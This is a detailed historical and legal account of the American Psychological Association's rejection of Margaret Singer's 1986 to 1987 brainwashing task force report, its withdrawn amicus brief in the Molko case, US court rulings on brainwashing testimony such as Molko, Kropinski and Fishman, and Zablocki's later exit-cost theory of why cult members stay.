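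In *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986* (Thomas, 1986), dated 29 December, Dorothy Thomas, who worked for the responsibility board, told the task force how the board had received its report. Reactions ranged from positive to mixed feelings about the report's narrow scope, but for the most part members thought it was a good report. These were first impressions, because members had not seen the draft before the meeting. They would now read it more carefully, and outside reviewers would comment before the board returned to it in May.

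### The brief in Molko

Meanwhile the directors were considering a court case on the same subject. David Molko and Tracy Leal were suing the Unification Church, and the lower courts had excluded the testimony of their experts, Singer and the psychiatrist Samuel Benson. Bersoff suggested that the APA submit an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. His firm then helped write it. The 23 scholars who signed it included Barker, Richardson, Robbins, Lewis and Bromley.

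California followed the general acceptance test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which required expert testimony to rest on theory accepted in its scientific field. Barker, Bettis and colleagues (1987), in *Brief Amicus Curiae of the American Psychological Association*, therefore had to show that scientists did not accept Singer's theory. Much of the literature they cited was their own. It was relevant because they had done a large share of the research, but a brief by one side's leading scholars was a poor measure of the whole field's opinion.

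They argued first that scientists cannot observe a person's will, so they cannot testify that someone overrode it. Scientists can observe the range of things people do in a given situation. Most people walk past a healthy beggar who asks for money, but most pay a mugger who holds a knife to their throat. The mugging is coercive because it narrows nearly everyone's behaviour. Fewer than one in ten guests at Unification Church workshops joined, so by this measure the workshops were not coercive.

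The measure is clear and testable, which Singer's was not. But it would count a free ice cream on a hot day as coercive if nearly everyone took one, and it would never treat as coercive a swindle that fools one target in fifty. The signatories recognized part of this problem when they allowed that the workshops might be coercive for a subgroup if people with certain traits typically joined. They pointed out that Singer and Benson had not tried to identify such a subgroup. They also claimed that the workshops dissuaded most guests, but the figures don't support that, because most guests would never have joined anyway.

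Barker and colleagues next argued that Singer had applied the prison-camp research too broadly. Schein had called the Chinese indoctrination of American prisoners a failure, even though those prisoners faced confinement, hunger and threats of death. They asked why weaker methods should work better on people who were free to leave. A defender of Singer could answer that a curious guest is easier to persuade than a captured enemy. That answer has some merit, but it makes the convert's own interest part of the explanation, as the sociologists had already argued.

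The signatories' criticism of Singer's method was the strongest part of the brief. She relied on interviews with 260 former members of the church, had no written record of most of them, and had never published a statistical breakdown that others could check. She had not compared these people with members who left on their own or with guests who declined to join. The signatories listed four other explanations for the distress she reported. It might have begun before membership, come from deprogramming, come from readjusting to life outside, or had the same cause as the decision to join, such as a bad family life. They then quoted a 1966 article in which Singer had made nearly the same objections to research on the personalities of allergy patients.

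The signatories were less careful with evidence on their own side. To show that membership tends to relieve distress, they cited Deutsch and Miller's clinical study of four Unification Church members. Singer's task force had cited the same study for its finding of hysterical and dependent traits, but a sample of four is too small to support either conclusion.

The legal arguments started from the plaintiffs' admissions that nobody had physically restrained them and that they knew which church they were joining. Claims of false imprisonment or fraud could therefore succeed only if the church had destroyed their capacity to choose, and the only evidence of that was the excluded expert testimony. (The California Supreme Court later disagreed about fraud.) The signatories also argued that the alleged techniques, such as fasting, hymns, confession and group prayer, were religious practices, which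 the state could restrict only for a compelling reason and under a rule that applied to everyone. A church could never know which converts a court would later find to have been coerced, so every conversion would expose it to a lawsuit. They cited the example of Thomas Aquinas, whose family kidnapped him from his order of begging friars.

Finally, they warned that if group pressure can cancel a person's choice to join a church, it could also excuse a young man whose gang had pressed him into robbing a bank. Langone and the lawyer Herbert Rosedale, also of the American Family Foundation, later pointed out that courts have long set aside wills for undue influence, the doctrine that lets a court undo a gift or contract when one party was improperly dominated. Cancelling a bequest to a manipulative nurse does not excuse anybody's crime, so a court can give relief to the person influenced without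 abandoning responsibility in general. This does not settle whether damages against a church are a suitable form of relief.

### The withdrawal

Members protested soon after the filing. West sent the APA's president a letter signed by about two dozen psychologists at his university. The directors reconsidered and voted narrowly to withdraw. In its motion of 24 March, the APA told the court that endorsing the brief before the task force finished its study had been premature. It added that it was not endorsing the opposite view and might still come to agree with the brief. The court let the APA withdraw, and the individual scholars remained on the brief.

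Fowler and Bigg (1989), the APA's chief executive and one of its legal staff, later reviewed the episode at a sociologist's request. They concluded that the APA had withdrawn for procedural reasons and had never rejected the brief as inaccurate. That is fair as far as it goes, but they made two mistakes about the order of events. They wrote that the responsibility board had not yet received the task force's report, although Thomas had recorded its arrival the previous autumn. They also put the outside reviews after the decision to withdraw, although the reviewers' letters are dated before the motion. The directors may not have seen those letters, which went to the responsibility board's office, but the APA already had two hostile reviews of Singer's report when it told the court that it was waiting for her findings.

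Fowler and Bigg also say that Bersoff raised the possibility of rejoining the case after the responsibility board rejected the report. Officials decided not to take the matter to the directors because of budget constraints and other pressing business. The APA thus had another opportunity to endorse the brief's claims about science and did not use it.

### The reviews and the memo of May 1987

The two outside reviewers were Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa and Jeffrey Fisher of the University of Connecticut. Both objected to the evidence and complained about the tone, and later writers have quoted the complaints about tone far more often.

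Fisher sympathised with a task force that had to make recommendations where "no good, hard data exist", but he objected that its conclusions went further than its material. He found no data behind the claim that a significant percentage of members is harmed, and no evidence that all 3,000 groups had the effects the report described. He considered the press stories self-selected, because newspapers report unusual events. He argued that the kind of dependency the report treated as cultic also occurs between doctors and patients, and that defining a cult did not show that any actual group fitted the definition. Researchers would have to establish that case by case. He thought the panel should have included a social psychologist who specialised in influence. He also wrote that the task force's own admission that no comparative data existed deserved much more weight in the conclusions.

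Beit-Hallahmi objected mainly that the task force had no theory. He did not think psychologists knew much about techniques of persuasion, honest or deceptive, and wrote, "We just don't know, and we should admit it." He called brainwashing a sensationalist label that explains nothing. He found the section on psychotherapy more convincing, and advised psychologists to clean up their own profession before picking on strange religions. Singer later alleged that he had a reputation for protecting the groups she was investigating. That is hard to reconcile with his letter, in which he said he had no sympathy for Moon or Scientology and tended to agree that various gurus were dishonest.

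The complaints about tone were severe. Beit-Hallahmi compared a page of stories about satanic cults to the National Enquirer, a supermarket tabloid. Fisher described the historical section as "hysterical ramblings" and accused the task force of using the deceptive techniques it was investigating. He also thought the story of a lawyer bitten by a rattlesnake that members of the group Synanon had put in his mailbox was too silly to include. The attack did happen, so Fisher was objecting to the report's taste. An overheated style gives readers a reason to distrust a report's judgement, but it has no bearing on whether recruiters can impair a person's ability to choose.

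Two members of the responsibility board also reviewed the report. One of them, Catherine Grady, objected to its substance, writing that the techniques were undefined and that nobody could tell them apart from methods used in advertising, elementary schools, mainstream churches and Weight Watchers (quoted in Introvigne, *Liar, Liar*). The continuum of influence was an attempt to answer this objection, but nobody had yet used it to measure anything.

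In the American Psychological Association (1987) memo of 11 May, the responsibility board thanked the task force but said it could not accept the report, which it said lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary for APA imprimatur". It asked task force members not to imply that the APA supported their views, and not to circulate the report without saying that the board had found it unacceptable. It added that, after much consideration, it did not believe it had "sufficient information available to guide us in taking a position on this issue". Langone recalled that a lawyer once gave him a copy without this last passage, which had apparently been lost in photocopying.

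### What "this issue" meant

Introvigne argues that the board was undecided only about the much larger problem of unethical and dishonest persuasion. He says the open issue cannot have been the report, because the board had just taken a position on it. He says it cannot have been brainwashing in new religions either, because that was the report's subject and the enclosed reviews had thoroughly refuted the idea. He adds that Singer herself stated in a later lawsuit that the APA had described its refusal as a rejection of the theory's scientific validity.

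Amitrani and Di Marzio answer that the issue was the one the responsibility board gave the task force in 1983, when it explicitly named religious groups and coercive persuasion. Their reading is better. The board could reject a badly argued report without deciding that its thesis was false, so Introvigne's second step does not follow. The board wrote that its reviewers agreed on the deficiencies "in the report", but it did not adopt everything they said about the theory. Singer's statement concerned how the APA had presented the refusal to others, which was part of what she was suing over.

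Amitrani and Di Marzio are less convincing when they suggest that something odd happened between December and May. They note that the board's office got a new director in January and that the directors then joined the Molko brief, and they ask what could have changed the board's mind. The two outside reviews are enough to explain it. Benjamin Zablocki, who thought the question of brainwashing was still open, told Amitrani and Di Marzio that the APA had been right to stay neutral. He also said that the task force had asked the APA to affirm brainwashing in religious groups as a proven fact. That overstates the draft, which had proposed to stop asking whether members were brainwashed and, as Fisher complained, did not mention cults in its recommendations.

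In 1990 the APA's division for psychologists interested in religion considered a resolution on brainwashing testimony. The version its leaders approved stated that there was "no consensus" that enough research existed to equate undue non-physical persuasion with the ordinary influence of religious groups. Both sides could accept this wording because it neither endorsed the theory nor called it false. In court, though, it favoured the religious groups. Under the general acceptance test, the party that offers an expert must show that the field accepts the expert's theory, so disagreement within the field hurts that party nearly as much as rejection of the theory. A federal judge excluded Singer's testimony in the Fishman case the same year.

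The memo is still disputed. In the preface to Rossi's *Kein Guru* (2021), Singer's co-author Janja Lalich blames apologists on the internet for spreading the claim that the APA does not support the concept of brainwashing. She is right that the APA never ruled against the concept, but the APA has not endorsed it either, and it told Singer's task force not to suggest otherwise.

### The lawsuits

Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe thought their opponents had organised the whole episode to stop them from testifying. In 1992 they sued the APA, the American Sociological Association and several scholars under federal racketeering law. They alleged defamation, fraud and a conspiracy involving improper influence on witnesses and false affidavits. The court dismissed the suit.

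Singer and Ofshe sued again in Alameda County, California, on 31 January 1994. According to Introvigne, they suggested that the religious movements had probably financed the alleged conspiracy. They lost the same year. Judge James Lamden described the parties as opposing camps in a long-standing debate over theories in psychology, and treated the First Amendment's protection of such debate as the central issue. He ordered Singer and Ofshe to pay $80,000 in legal fees under a state law against suits that punish people for exercising their right to free speech. Singer said afterwards that the case was about outsiders co-opting the two associations, not free speech, and that she and Ofshe would sue their own lawyer for malpractice. Neither court had to decide whether coercive persuasion was a sound theory, or whether the APA had ever rejected it.

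## Brainwashing claims in American courts, 1977 to 1990

Richard Delgado's 1977 law review article "Religious Totalism" gave lawyers a way to challenge a conversion even if the convert joined knowing exactly what the group was. Its five-step argument borrows the idea of informed consent. Judges were still citing the article in 1988.

1. Consent is valid only if the person has knowledge and capacity at the same time. Knowledge means knowing what they are agreeing to, and capacity means being able to weigh it.
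2. When recruiters first approach someone, that person can usually judge an offer well enough, but the recruiters hide that they represent a religious group.
3. The person accepts a smaller invitation, such as a dinner or a few days in the country. There, as Delgado put it in a later article, peer pressure, isolation, lack of sleep and food, and the manipulation of guilt and anxiety impair their ability to decide.
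4. The group reveals its name and its demands only after this impairment has set in.
5. The recruit therefore never has knowledge and capacity together, and formally joining at the end of the process does not count as consent.

The argument depends on the order of these events. A seminary may also isolate its students, tire them and dwell on their sins, but they know what a seminary is when they apply, so they consent while they can still judge. Delgado's side could therefore answer opponents who said the new religions used much the same methods as other institutions. The argument can also fail on the facts in two places. The second step fails if recruiters named the group at the start, and the third fails if the recruit could still think clearly when the truth came out, in which case staying amounts to agreement.

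In 1982 Delgado proposed that recruiters should have to obtain informed consent before trying to convert anyone, so that people would know what they were agreeing to beforehand. In *When Religious Exercise Is Not Free* (1984), he also defended deprogramming for members who could not understand or overcome the influences that had led them to join. That goes well beyond the original argument, since a person's invalid consent to one process does not authorise strangers to impose another. Delgado had also claimed that one of his legal models could avoid the question of whether members had joined voluntarily. A speaker replied in *Extemporaneous Remarks*, published by the same law review, that the question remained and that the First Amendment protects a person who suggests chanting to someone else.

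### David Molko and Tracy Leal

The fullest test of the argument was David Molko and Tracy Leal's suit against the Unification Church. Writing for the California Supreme Court in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn*, Mosk (1988) recounted the events largely as Molko and Leal described them. He did so because the trial court had dismissed the suit without a trial, and judges reviewing such a ruling must read the evidence in favour of the side that lost. No jury had tested the account that follows.

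Molko was 27 and had recently passed the Pennsylvania bar exam when he came to San Francisco, unsure what to do next. At a bus stop on 21 January 1979, two men told him they lived in an "international community" whose members met in the evenings to discuss important issues. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. He went to dinner at their house, where members kept him apart from the other guests and talked to him constantly. They showed slides of a farm at Boonville and said a van was leaving for it in a few minutes. He had no luggage and wanted time to think, but they pressed him and he went.

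At Boonville a member accompanied him everywhere, even to the bathroom. The day began with group exercises and breakfast, then a lecture and a small-group discussion of it. After lunch there was more exercise, another lecture, another discussion and a break for a shower. After dinner people gave testimonials, sang and held one more discussion. The lectures ran on a two-day cycle, and on Wednesday the lecturers began repeating them word for word.

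On the Tuesday, Molko asked the group's name. A member told him it was the Creative Community Project and had no tie to any religious organisation. When he said he wanted to go back to the city, members told him he was free to leave and that a bus would go at three in the morning, but they urged him to stay for important information still to come, and he stayed. On his twelfth day he asked again, and a member named Gloria told him the group was part of the Unification Church. She said that people who had heard bad stories about the church tended not to listen if they knew its name first. Molko was angry and confused, but he agreed to stay and try to work it out.

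Leal was 19 and changing buses in San Francisco on her way to visit a university. She told the recruiters that she did not want to get involved with a religious group, and they said only that their people came from different religious backgrounds. On her second day at Boonville she asked whether they were "Moonies". A co-director said no, they were a form of Christian group that kept quiet about it at first to avoid frightening people away. About two weeks later the recruiters again denied being Moonies, but that evening they said they followed some of Moon's teachings.

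| | Molko | Leal |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | 21 January 1979 | June 1979 |
| Learned that the group was the Unification Church | 12th day | 22 days after first contact |
| Joined formally | Around April, roughly two months later | About the end of September, roughly three months later |
| Deprogrammers abducted them | On leaving the last session of the California bar examination | On a Los Angeles street, 29 October |

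The recruiters' denials match Delgado's second step almost exactly, and Gloria's explanation matches the fourth. The third step fits less well. Molko ended his days exhausted, but he had three meals and fell asleep quickly, so his account supports isolation and peer pressure much better than lack of food or sleep. The argument is also harder to make because Molko joined long after learning the truth. He spent five to seven more weeks in training, refused his parents' request that he come home briefly, and gave the church $6,000 in early April after leaders told him it desperately needed money for taxes. For Delgado's argument to apply to both the gift and the joining, Molko's judgement must have stayed impaired throughout. By then the church had taught him that his parents were agents of Satan, which might explain how the impairment lasted, or might simply be something he had come to believe.

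### What the California Supreme Court decided

A plaintiff suing for fraud must show that the defendant knowingly made a false statement or concealed something, and meant the plaintiff to rely on it. The plaintiff must also show justifiable reliance and resulting damage. The church argued that Molko and Leal could not have relied on its lies when they joined, because they knew the truth by then. For the purposes of this argument, it conceded that it had lied and had meant them to rely on the lies, and it did not contest the damage. Molko and Leal answered, following Delgado, that the church had lied to get them into a setting where it could break down their judgement, and that telling them the truth afterwards did not remedy this.

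The court ruled six to one on 17 October 1988 that a jury should hear the case. It revived the claims for fraud and intentional infliction of emotional distress, as well as Molko's claim for the return of $6,000 that he said the church had obtained by undue influence. It upheld the dismissal of Leal's claim for false imprisonment. She admitted that nobody had physically restrained or threatened her, and said she stayed because she had come to believe that her family would be damned in hell if she left. Mosk held that threats of divine retribution are protected religious speech.

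Mosk declined to decide whether brainwashing exists. He noted that some respected authorities thought it real and effective, while others thought it a myth or effective only with physical abuse or restraint. "We need not resolve the controversy," he wrote, because the disagreement showed that there was a question of fact for a jury. The jury would have to decide whether the forms that Molko and Leal signed before the trip to Boonville had named the church, as the church claimed, and whether coercive persuasion had left them unable to respond independently when they learned the truth.

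The ruling on Singer's evidence was just as limited, and Mosk never ruled that her theory passed the general acceptance test. The lower courts had excluded declarations by Singer and the psychiatrist Samuel Benson because the declarations seemed to conflict with the plaintiffs' own testimony and raised questions about religious belief. Mosk rejected both reasons. But he added that the plaintiffs' own statements were enough to raise the issue without the experts, and he refused to consider objections the church had not made in the lower court.

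The First Amendment protects religious belief absolutely but religious conduct only up to a point, and Mosk treated lying to recruits as conduct. Citing Schein, he wrote that a novice entering a monastery submits knowingly and voluntarily to coercive influence, which is quite different from subjecting someone to coercive persuasion without their knowledge or consent. He considered the burden of fraud liability small because the church could still preach, recruit on the street, raise money and live communally. He also distinguished Katz, in which parents had asked the courts to override their children's current faith. Molko and Leal were complaining about their own past, and they said their beliefs had been sincere at the time. The court therefore allowed that a commitment could be entirely sincere and still result from a wrong done to the person who held it.

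Mosk had to show that the state had a compelling interest in allowing the suit and that no milder measure would do. He rejected three alternatives as heavier burdens on religion: making brainwashing a crime, letting families force deprogramming on a member, and Delgado's own proposal for informed consent. His argument for a compelling interest is the weak point. Citing Delgado's 1977 article, Mosk wrote that many people who undergo coercive persuasion develop serious disorders, up to and including schizophrenia and suicide. It is hard to see how a court can rely on the harm brainwashing does while leaving open whether brainwashing exists.

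Scholars pressed this objection when the church asked the United States Supreme Court to take the case. *Brief Amicus Curiae*, which the American Sociological Association joined in May 1989, called coercive persuasion the "missing link" between the lies and the harm. Without it, the scholars argued, the plaintiffs had learned the truth and then joined. They said the theory's validity was a general fact that judges had to settle before allowing any burden on religion, and that the answer should not vary from jury to jury. Their argument seems right about the compelling interest, which has to exist independently of what happened to Molko. It is less persuasive about the lies, since a court can see without any psychological theory that a recruiter told Leal something false about the one thing she had said she wanted to avoid.

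### The dissent and the appeal

Carl Anderson, an appeal judge sitting by special appointment, dissented from the parts of Mosk's decision that sent claims to trial. He argued that Molko and Leal had not relied on the lies when they joined, because they had reasons of their own. Molko wanted to become a better person and enjoyed the company, especially that of Gloria and a member named Bethie. Leal said she had been longing for affection and that leaving was hard because of "large doses of attention and listening and care". Anderson cited the legal scholar Robert Shapiro, who held that a convert who learns of a deception can still ratify the belief if he or she can still evaluate it.

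Anderson also pointed to signs that Molko could still think for himself. Molko resented the lectures and told others so in private. He once threatened to smash a member in the face for following him. He still doubted that Moon was the Messiah. When he gave the church $6,000, he kept back several thousand dollars more without telling it, and testified that he "drew the line" there. Mosk had adopted a definition of brainwashing from Peterson under which the victim ends in "unyielding compliance", and Molko did not meet it. Delgado's argument requires only that Molko could no longer weigh whether to belong, and a man who cannot imagine leaving can still refuse to hand over all his savings.

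Anderson objected more broadly that the alleged methods were ordinary religious practices. Monasteries separate people from the world, Mennonites teach that a believer must be ready to forsake family, and many churches promise salvation and threaten damnation. He argued that a jury deciding whether the church had brainwashed someone would in practice be judging the faith, which the Katz court had refused to do. He cited decisions from other states, including Meroni, in which a New York appeal court dismissed a suit over a young man who killed himself after a month in the Unification Church's programme. That court had described fasting, chanting, confession and a strict timetable as accepted ways of winning converts. Anderson's comparison is a good argument against any claim that the methods alone are wrongful. It does not answer the point about order, because people who enter a monastery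 know what it is before they go in.

His argument about causation was stronger. The lies brought Molko and Leal to Boonville, but most of what they complained of happened later. A claim limited to the first 12 or 22 days would have needed no theory of brainwashing, though the damages would probably have been small.

The Los Angeles Times article *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* quoted the church's lawyer, Jeffrey Ross, who said the ruling put anyone who wanted to speak about his religious beliefs "at peril". He expected to win at trial because, he said, the allegations were false. Leal's father, a lawyer who represented her, answered that recruiters only had to refrain from presenting themselves as something they were not. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1989, which left the California ruling standing. That ruling awarded no damages but allowed the plaintiffs to go to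 trial.

Some brainwashing claims still failed in California after Molko. The Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules* reported that in 1989 an appeal court there overturned a finding that the Hare Krishnas had brainwashed a girl from Cypress. The case had produced an award of $9.7 million, and a spokesman for the movement said that paying it would have forced them to sell six temples.

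### Undue influence and forced labour

Molko's claim for his $6,000 relied on the older doctrine of undue influence. Mosk mentioned a 1958 case in which religious advisers had unduly influenced a will that left most of an estate to a church rest home. In 1987 a bankruptcy court set aside a young woman's gift because her pastor had used undue influence, but a higher court later reversed part of that decision. Wrosch (1992) explains in *Undue Influence, Involuntary Servitude and Brainwashing* that the giver must show that they were susceptible, that the recipient deceived or improperly influenced them, and that they submitted to the "overmastering effect" of that influence. The giver does not have to show force, because psychological pressure is enough.

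The Supreme Court took a stricter view of forced labour in *United States v. Kozminski* (1988). Two men with intellectual disabilities had worked on a farm, one for more than ten years and the other for sixteen. They worked seven days a week, often for 17 hours a day, at first for $15 a week and eventually for nothing. The Court held that to prove involuntary servitude, prosecutors must show that the defendant used physical or legal threats, and that psychological coercion is not enough. In suits against religious groups, some courts followed this strict approach and others the looser one.

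Wrosch argued that all three kinds of case involve a stronger party wearing down a weaker one over a long period, and that courts should judge them all by a modified undue influence test. An advantage of her proposal is that it doesn't require a scientific theory of how minds change. However, undoing a gift only returns money to the giver, damages against a church are more serious, and a conviction for involuntary servitude can send someone to prison, so there is good reason for the criminal standard to be higher.

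### Kropinski and the general acceptance test

Robert Kropinski, who had spent 11 years in Transcendental Meditation, said that its organisations had falsely promised him he could learn to fly. The Washington Post's *Man Who Said He Didn't Get To Fly Awarded $138,000* (1987) reports that a federal jury in Washington found two of the organisations liable for fraud and negligence and awarded him $137,890, but refused punitive damages. The trial judge had let Singer testify that the movement's programme was a system of thought reform, and that such a system could work without physical threats.

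The federal appeals court in Washington unanimously ruled in 1988 that the judge should not have admitted her testimony. Jensen (1990), in *United States v. Fishman*, quotes the court's reason, that Kropinski had offered no evidence that her theory "has a significant following in the scientific community, let alone general acceptance". The judges mentioned both standards because courts in the District of Columbia had applied the general acceptance test only in criminal cases, and they thought a civil case might require less, perhaps a significant following. They left the trial court to reconsider whether such testimony was admissible, so Kropinski could still try to supply the missing evidence.

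### United States v. Fishman

The case of Steven Fishman left a much fuller court record. Prosecutors charged him in September 1988 with eleven counts of mail fraud, alleging that he had fraudulently obtained money and securities from shareholder lawsuit settlements between 1983 and 1988. He pleaded insanity, arguing in part that the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. Soldiers accused of collaborating in Korea had raised brainwashing defences in the 1950s. The newspaper heiress Patricia Hearst, who was kidnapped and later tried for bank robbery, also raised one but was convicted in 1976. Delgado had published a proposal for such a defence in 1978.

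Singer was ready to testify that Fishman had always been suggestible, obsessive and strange, and that Scientology's influence on someone in that condition had left him living in a delusion for at least five years. Ofshe would have described a long, organised programme that led Fishman to think the fraud was not wrong, and would have called him little more than a clerk or fall guy. The prosecutors asked Judge D. Lowell Jensen to exclude both experts' testimony.

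Under the general acceptance test, Fishman had the burden of proof because he was offering the experts. Neither side seriously disputed that the relevant scientific field was the one represented by the APA and the American Sociological Association. Fishman filed many statements from reputable psychologists and sociologists who agreed with Singer and Ofshe, and the prosecutors filed an equal number from others who disagreed. Jensen therefore gave more weight to the two associations. Each had joined a brief against the theory in Molko and later withdrawn its name, and neither had endorsed the theory. He noted that Lifton himself had written that cults were mainly a social and historical issue and that the law was not the best way to address them. Jensen concluded that, at best, the experts disagreed about whether there was agreement on the theory.

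Part of his account of the APA was wrong. He wrote that it had joined the Molko brief before Singer's task force finished its report, though it joined afterwards, and he dated its rejection of the report to October 1988 instead of May 1987. He also left out the responsibility board's admission that it lacked the information to take a position. If the APA had waited for Singer's report, studied it and found her science inadequate, that would have been stronger evidence against her than what it actually did. The errors probably did not change the result, because Fishman had to prove that the science was accepted, and an undecided APA did not help him do that.

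Jensen rejected the prosecutors' argument that Lifton and Schein had treated physical force as essential. He quoted Schein's statement that coercive persuasion applies wherever "physical, social or psychological forces" keep someone from leaving, and said that both men described a continuum from physical coercion to independent choice. The continuum included new religions, college fraternities, the armed forces and Alcoholics Anonymous. Jensen thus disagreed with the scholars' 1989 brief, which had called physical coercion the indispensable element. He accepted Singer's reading of the founding texts but ruled against her because too few of her colleagues had followed her in applying them to new religions.

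Although Jensen and Mosk reached opposite results, both wrongly described Lifton and Schein as concluding that brainwashing was "remarkably effective". Lifton found only one lasting convert among his 25 Western subjects, and Schein and his co-authors thought the indoctrination of American soldiers had largely failed.

Jensen took his scientific objection from the APA brief, which had compared a beggar with a mugger and argued that scientists cannot observe a person's will. Singer and Ofshe claimed they could tell when pressure without force had overcome a particular person's will, but Jensen found no agreement on whether that happens or how to measure it.

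The ruling still left Singer a good deal to say. Jensen allowed her to:

- describe her examination of Fishman and give her opinion of his state of mind at the time of the crimes;
- say whether he had a mental disease or defect that kept him from understanding what he was doing or that it was wrong;
- repeat what he had told her about his experiences in Scientology, as part of that examination.

She could not use thought reform to explain how Fishman had reached that state. She also could not argue that he had lost control of his will, because in 1984 Congress had limited the federal insanity defence to people whose illness prevents them from understanding their conduct. The brainwashing theory was mainly about the will, so it would have fitted that defence poorly even if every psychologist had accepted it. Jensen also barred the defence of diminished capacity, under which Fishman would have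 argued that he could not form the intent to defraud, because the excluded testimony was his only evidence for that defence.

Jensen excluded all of Ofshe's testimony, and said he would have done so even if the theory had been generally accepted. As a sociologist, Ofshe was not qualified to diagnose Fishman or, in Jensen's view, Scientologists as a group. Jensen also thought a general account of the church's practices would confuse the jury and prejudice it against the church more than it would help.

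### Later uses of Fishman

Churches and other defendants quickly used these decisions. In *Motion to Exclude Testimony of Margaret Singer* (1991), filed in the Aznaran suit against the Church of Scientology, lawyers cited Kropinski and a March 1991 decision in another Transcendental Meditation case. They also argued that Singer was too biased to testify as an expert.

Later courts cited Jensen's ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in different ways. The court in State v. Luff noted it when upholding a trial judge's decision to exclude expert testimony. In Hendel v. World Plan Executive Council, another case against a Transcendental Meditation organisation, the court repeated his phrase about the "significant rejection" of Singer's views. The court in Williamson v. State cited the ruling for the finding that Ofshe's opinion lacked acceptance. In U.S.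 v. Shore, the court was considering a lighter sentence and cited the ruling only on the meaning of diminished capacity; brainwashing was not at issue.

The reputation of *Fishman* outlasted its legal basis. In 1993 the Supreme Court held in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* that general acceptance was no longer a precondition for scientific testimony in federal courts. Judges would now ask whether the expert's knowledge was scientific and would help the jury. State courts could keep the old test or adopt the new one. Federal judges could no longer exclude an expert's testimony simply because colleagues were divided, but the lack of any way to measure a loss of free will would still count against it.

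Criminal defendants had little success with other versions of the argument. *Between Belief and Delusion*, a review of appeal cases in a journal of psychiatry and law, found that no cult member had yet won an insanity defence to murder based on cult involvement. Psychiatrists had given these defendants many diagnoses that could have qualified. However, the insanity defence was narrow for everyone, so these failures are weak evidence about brainwashing.

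### Expert disagreement and the truth of the theory

| Case | Who claimed brainwashing | Question about the science | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molko (1988) | Two former members suing a church | Did respected experts disagree? | Yes, so a jury could hear the claims |
| Kropinski (1988) | A former member suing two organisations | Had he shown a significant following for the theory? | No, so the trial judge should not have admitted it |
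| Fishman (1990) | A defendant charged with fraud | Had he shown general acceptance? | No, so his experts could not rely on it |

The same split among experts helped Molko, because the church wanted to end the case without a trial and any real dispute about the facts counted against it. It hurt Fishman because he wanted a jury to hear an expert, and any real dispute about the theory counted against him. If the rules had required the prosecutors to prove that scientists had generally rejected Singer's theory, they would probably have failed too, since they had only as many statements as Fishman did. A judge applying the general acceptance test asks how many scientists in a field accept a theory at the time, and scientists can be slow to accept a true theory or quick to accept a false one.

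The exclusions are still some evidence that the theory lacked scientific support. Jensen stressed that Fishman, unlike Kropinski, had had ample opportunity to show that the field accepted the theory. A supporter with a published test that used a comparison group and could distinguish an overpowered will from a changed mind would have had every reason to produce it. By 1990 Singer had been interviewing former members for well over a decade, yet nobody presented such a test to the court. Convincing evidence therefore probably did not exist at the time. This does not show that the process never happens, because nobody had done a study that could have detected it.

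The three decisions also addressed a narrower claim than the one most parents had in mind. Jensen excluded testimony that experts can identify when pressure without force has overcome someone's will. He did not consider whether recruiters had lied to Fishman, or what Fishman would have lost by leaving. In Molko, the church conceded the lies for the sake of argument, and the judges did not need expert testimony to understand why the lies were wrong.

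## Theories of staying and newer laws on psychological subjection, 1993 to 2026

The counts of recruits had weakened the brainwashing theory mainly as an explanation of how people join. Singer placed the process in the first weeks of contact, but most of the workshop guests Barker studied did not join. Her figures were weaker evidence against brainwashing among the few who were still members two years later. In the 1990s the sociologists Benjamin Zablocki and Stephen Kent began asking why such members stay, and they kept the word "brainwashing" for their explanation.

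Zablocki taught at Rutgers University. As a graduate student in the 1960s he bought a $99 bus pass and visited every religious commune he could find, according to Allen (1998), in *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*. In group after group he met members who had lost weight, withdrawn from company and become hard to talk to. He first took this for the kind of spiritual crisis that Christian mystics describe. He changed his mind after reading Lifton and Schein, because members told him about lost sleep and written confessions that their leaders had rejected as inadequate. He thought that full commitment usually took months or years, and that brainwashing could happen only at that late stage. He refused to be an expert witness, saying that he wouldn't trust himself as a scholar while one side was paying him.

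### Zablocki's exit-cost theory

Zablocki introduced the idea in a two-part article whose second half, *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), presented brainwashing as one factor to examine in studying why people leave groups or stay. He gave the full theory in 2001, as eight definitions and twelve hypotheses, and reprinted it in Zablocki (2005). It has nothing to say about recruitment. It assumes that a charismatic leader can attract followers by ordinary means, and that the group's affection and vision persuade some of them to accept a much harder training. The theory then makes these claims:

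1. The group is totalist, as measured by Lifton's eight features. Totalism is necessary for brainwashing but not sufficient, since some totalist leaders don't want to use it or haven't discovered how.
2. The group puts the member through three phases. It strips away old convictions and relationships, leads the member to identify with the group, and brings about a symbolic death and rebirth. Leaders alternate between attack and leniency, and demand one confession after another.
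3. The member changes in two ways. One is "hyper credulity", a settled readiness to believe whatever the leader teaches at the moment. The other is "relational enmeshment", in which the member's self-esteem depends on belonging.
4. Together these changes raise the member's exit costs. The thought of expulsion causes panic, so the member will comply with almost any demand to avoid it.
5. The member becomes a "deployable agent", someone who goes on obeying when nobody is watching. The group then spends less on surveillance, and it makes sense to keep the programme only if this saves more than the programme costs.

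Zablocki proposed ways to observe most of this. Exit costs are the size of the bribe it would take to make someone leave. If a member would leave for $10,000 one year but for no less than $100,000 the next, her exit costs have risen. A questionnaire could measure emotional costs, much as psychologists measure self-esteem. Researchers could then compare the same people before and after the three phases. They could tell obedience from sincere agreement by recording the order in which the leader's and followers' beliefs change. If followers obey uncritically, the leader always changes first and they follow quickly, whereas followers who sincerely agree sometimes change first. The theory fails in any group whose members obey only while the training lasts.

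These proposals were far more specific than anything Singer had offered in court. But the size of the bribe measures what a member would lose by leaving, and a contented member would lose a great deal. Someone happily married for forty years might refuse a million dollars to leave, and an elderly monk might refuse any sum, though both would have named a lower price in their first year. To show that the three phases had raised the price, researchers would need to compare members who had gone through them with members who had belonged for just as long but had not. Zablocki allowed for statistical controls of this kind, but even a rise that held up under them would not show whether members were trapped or devoted.

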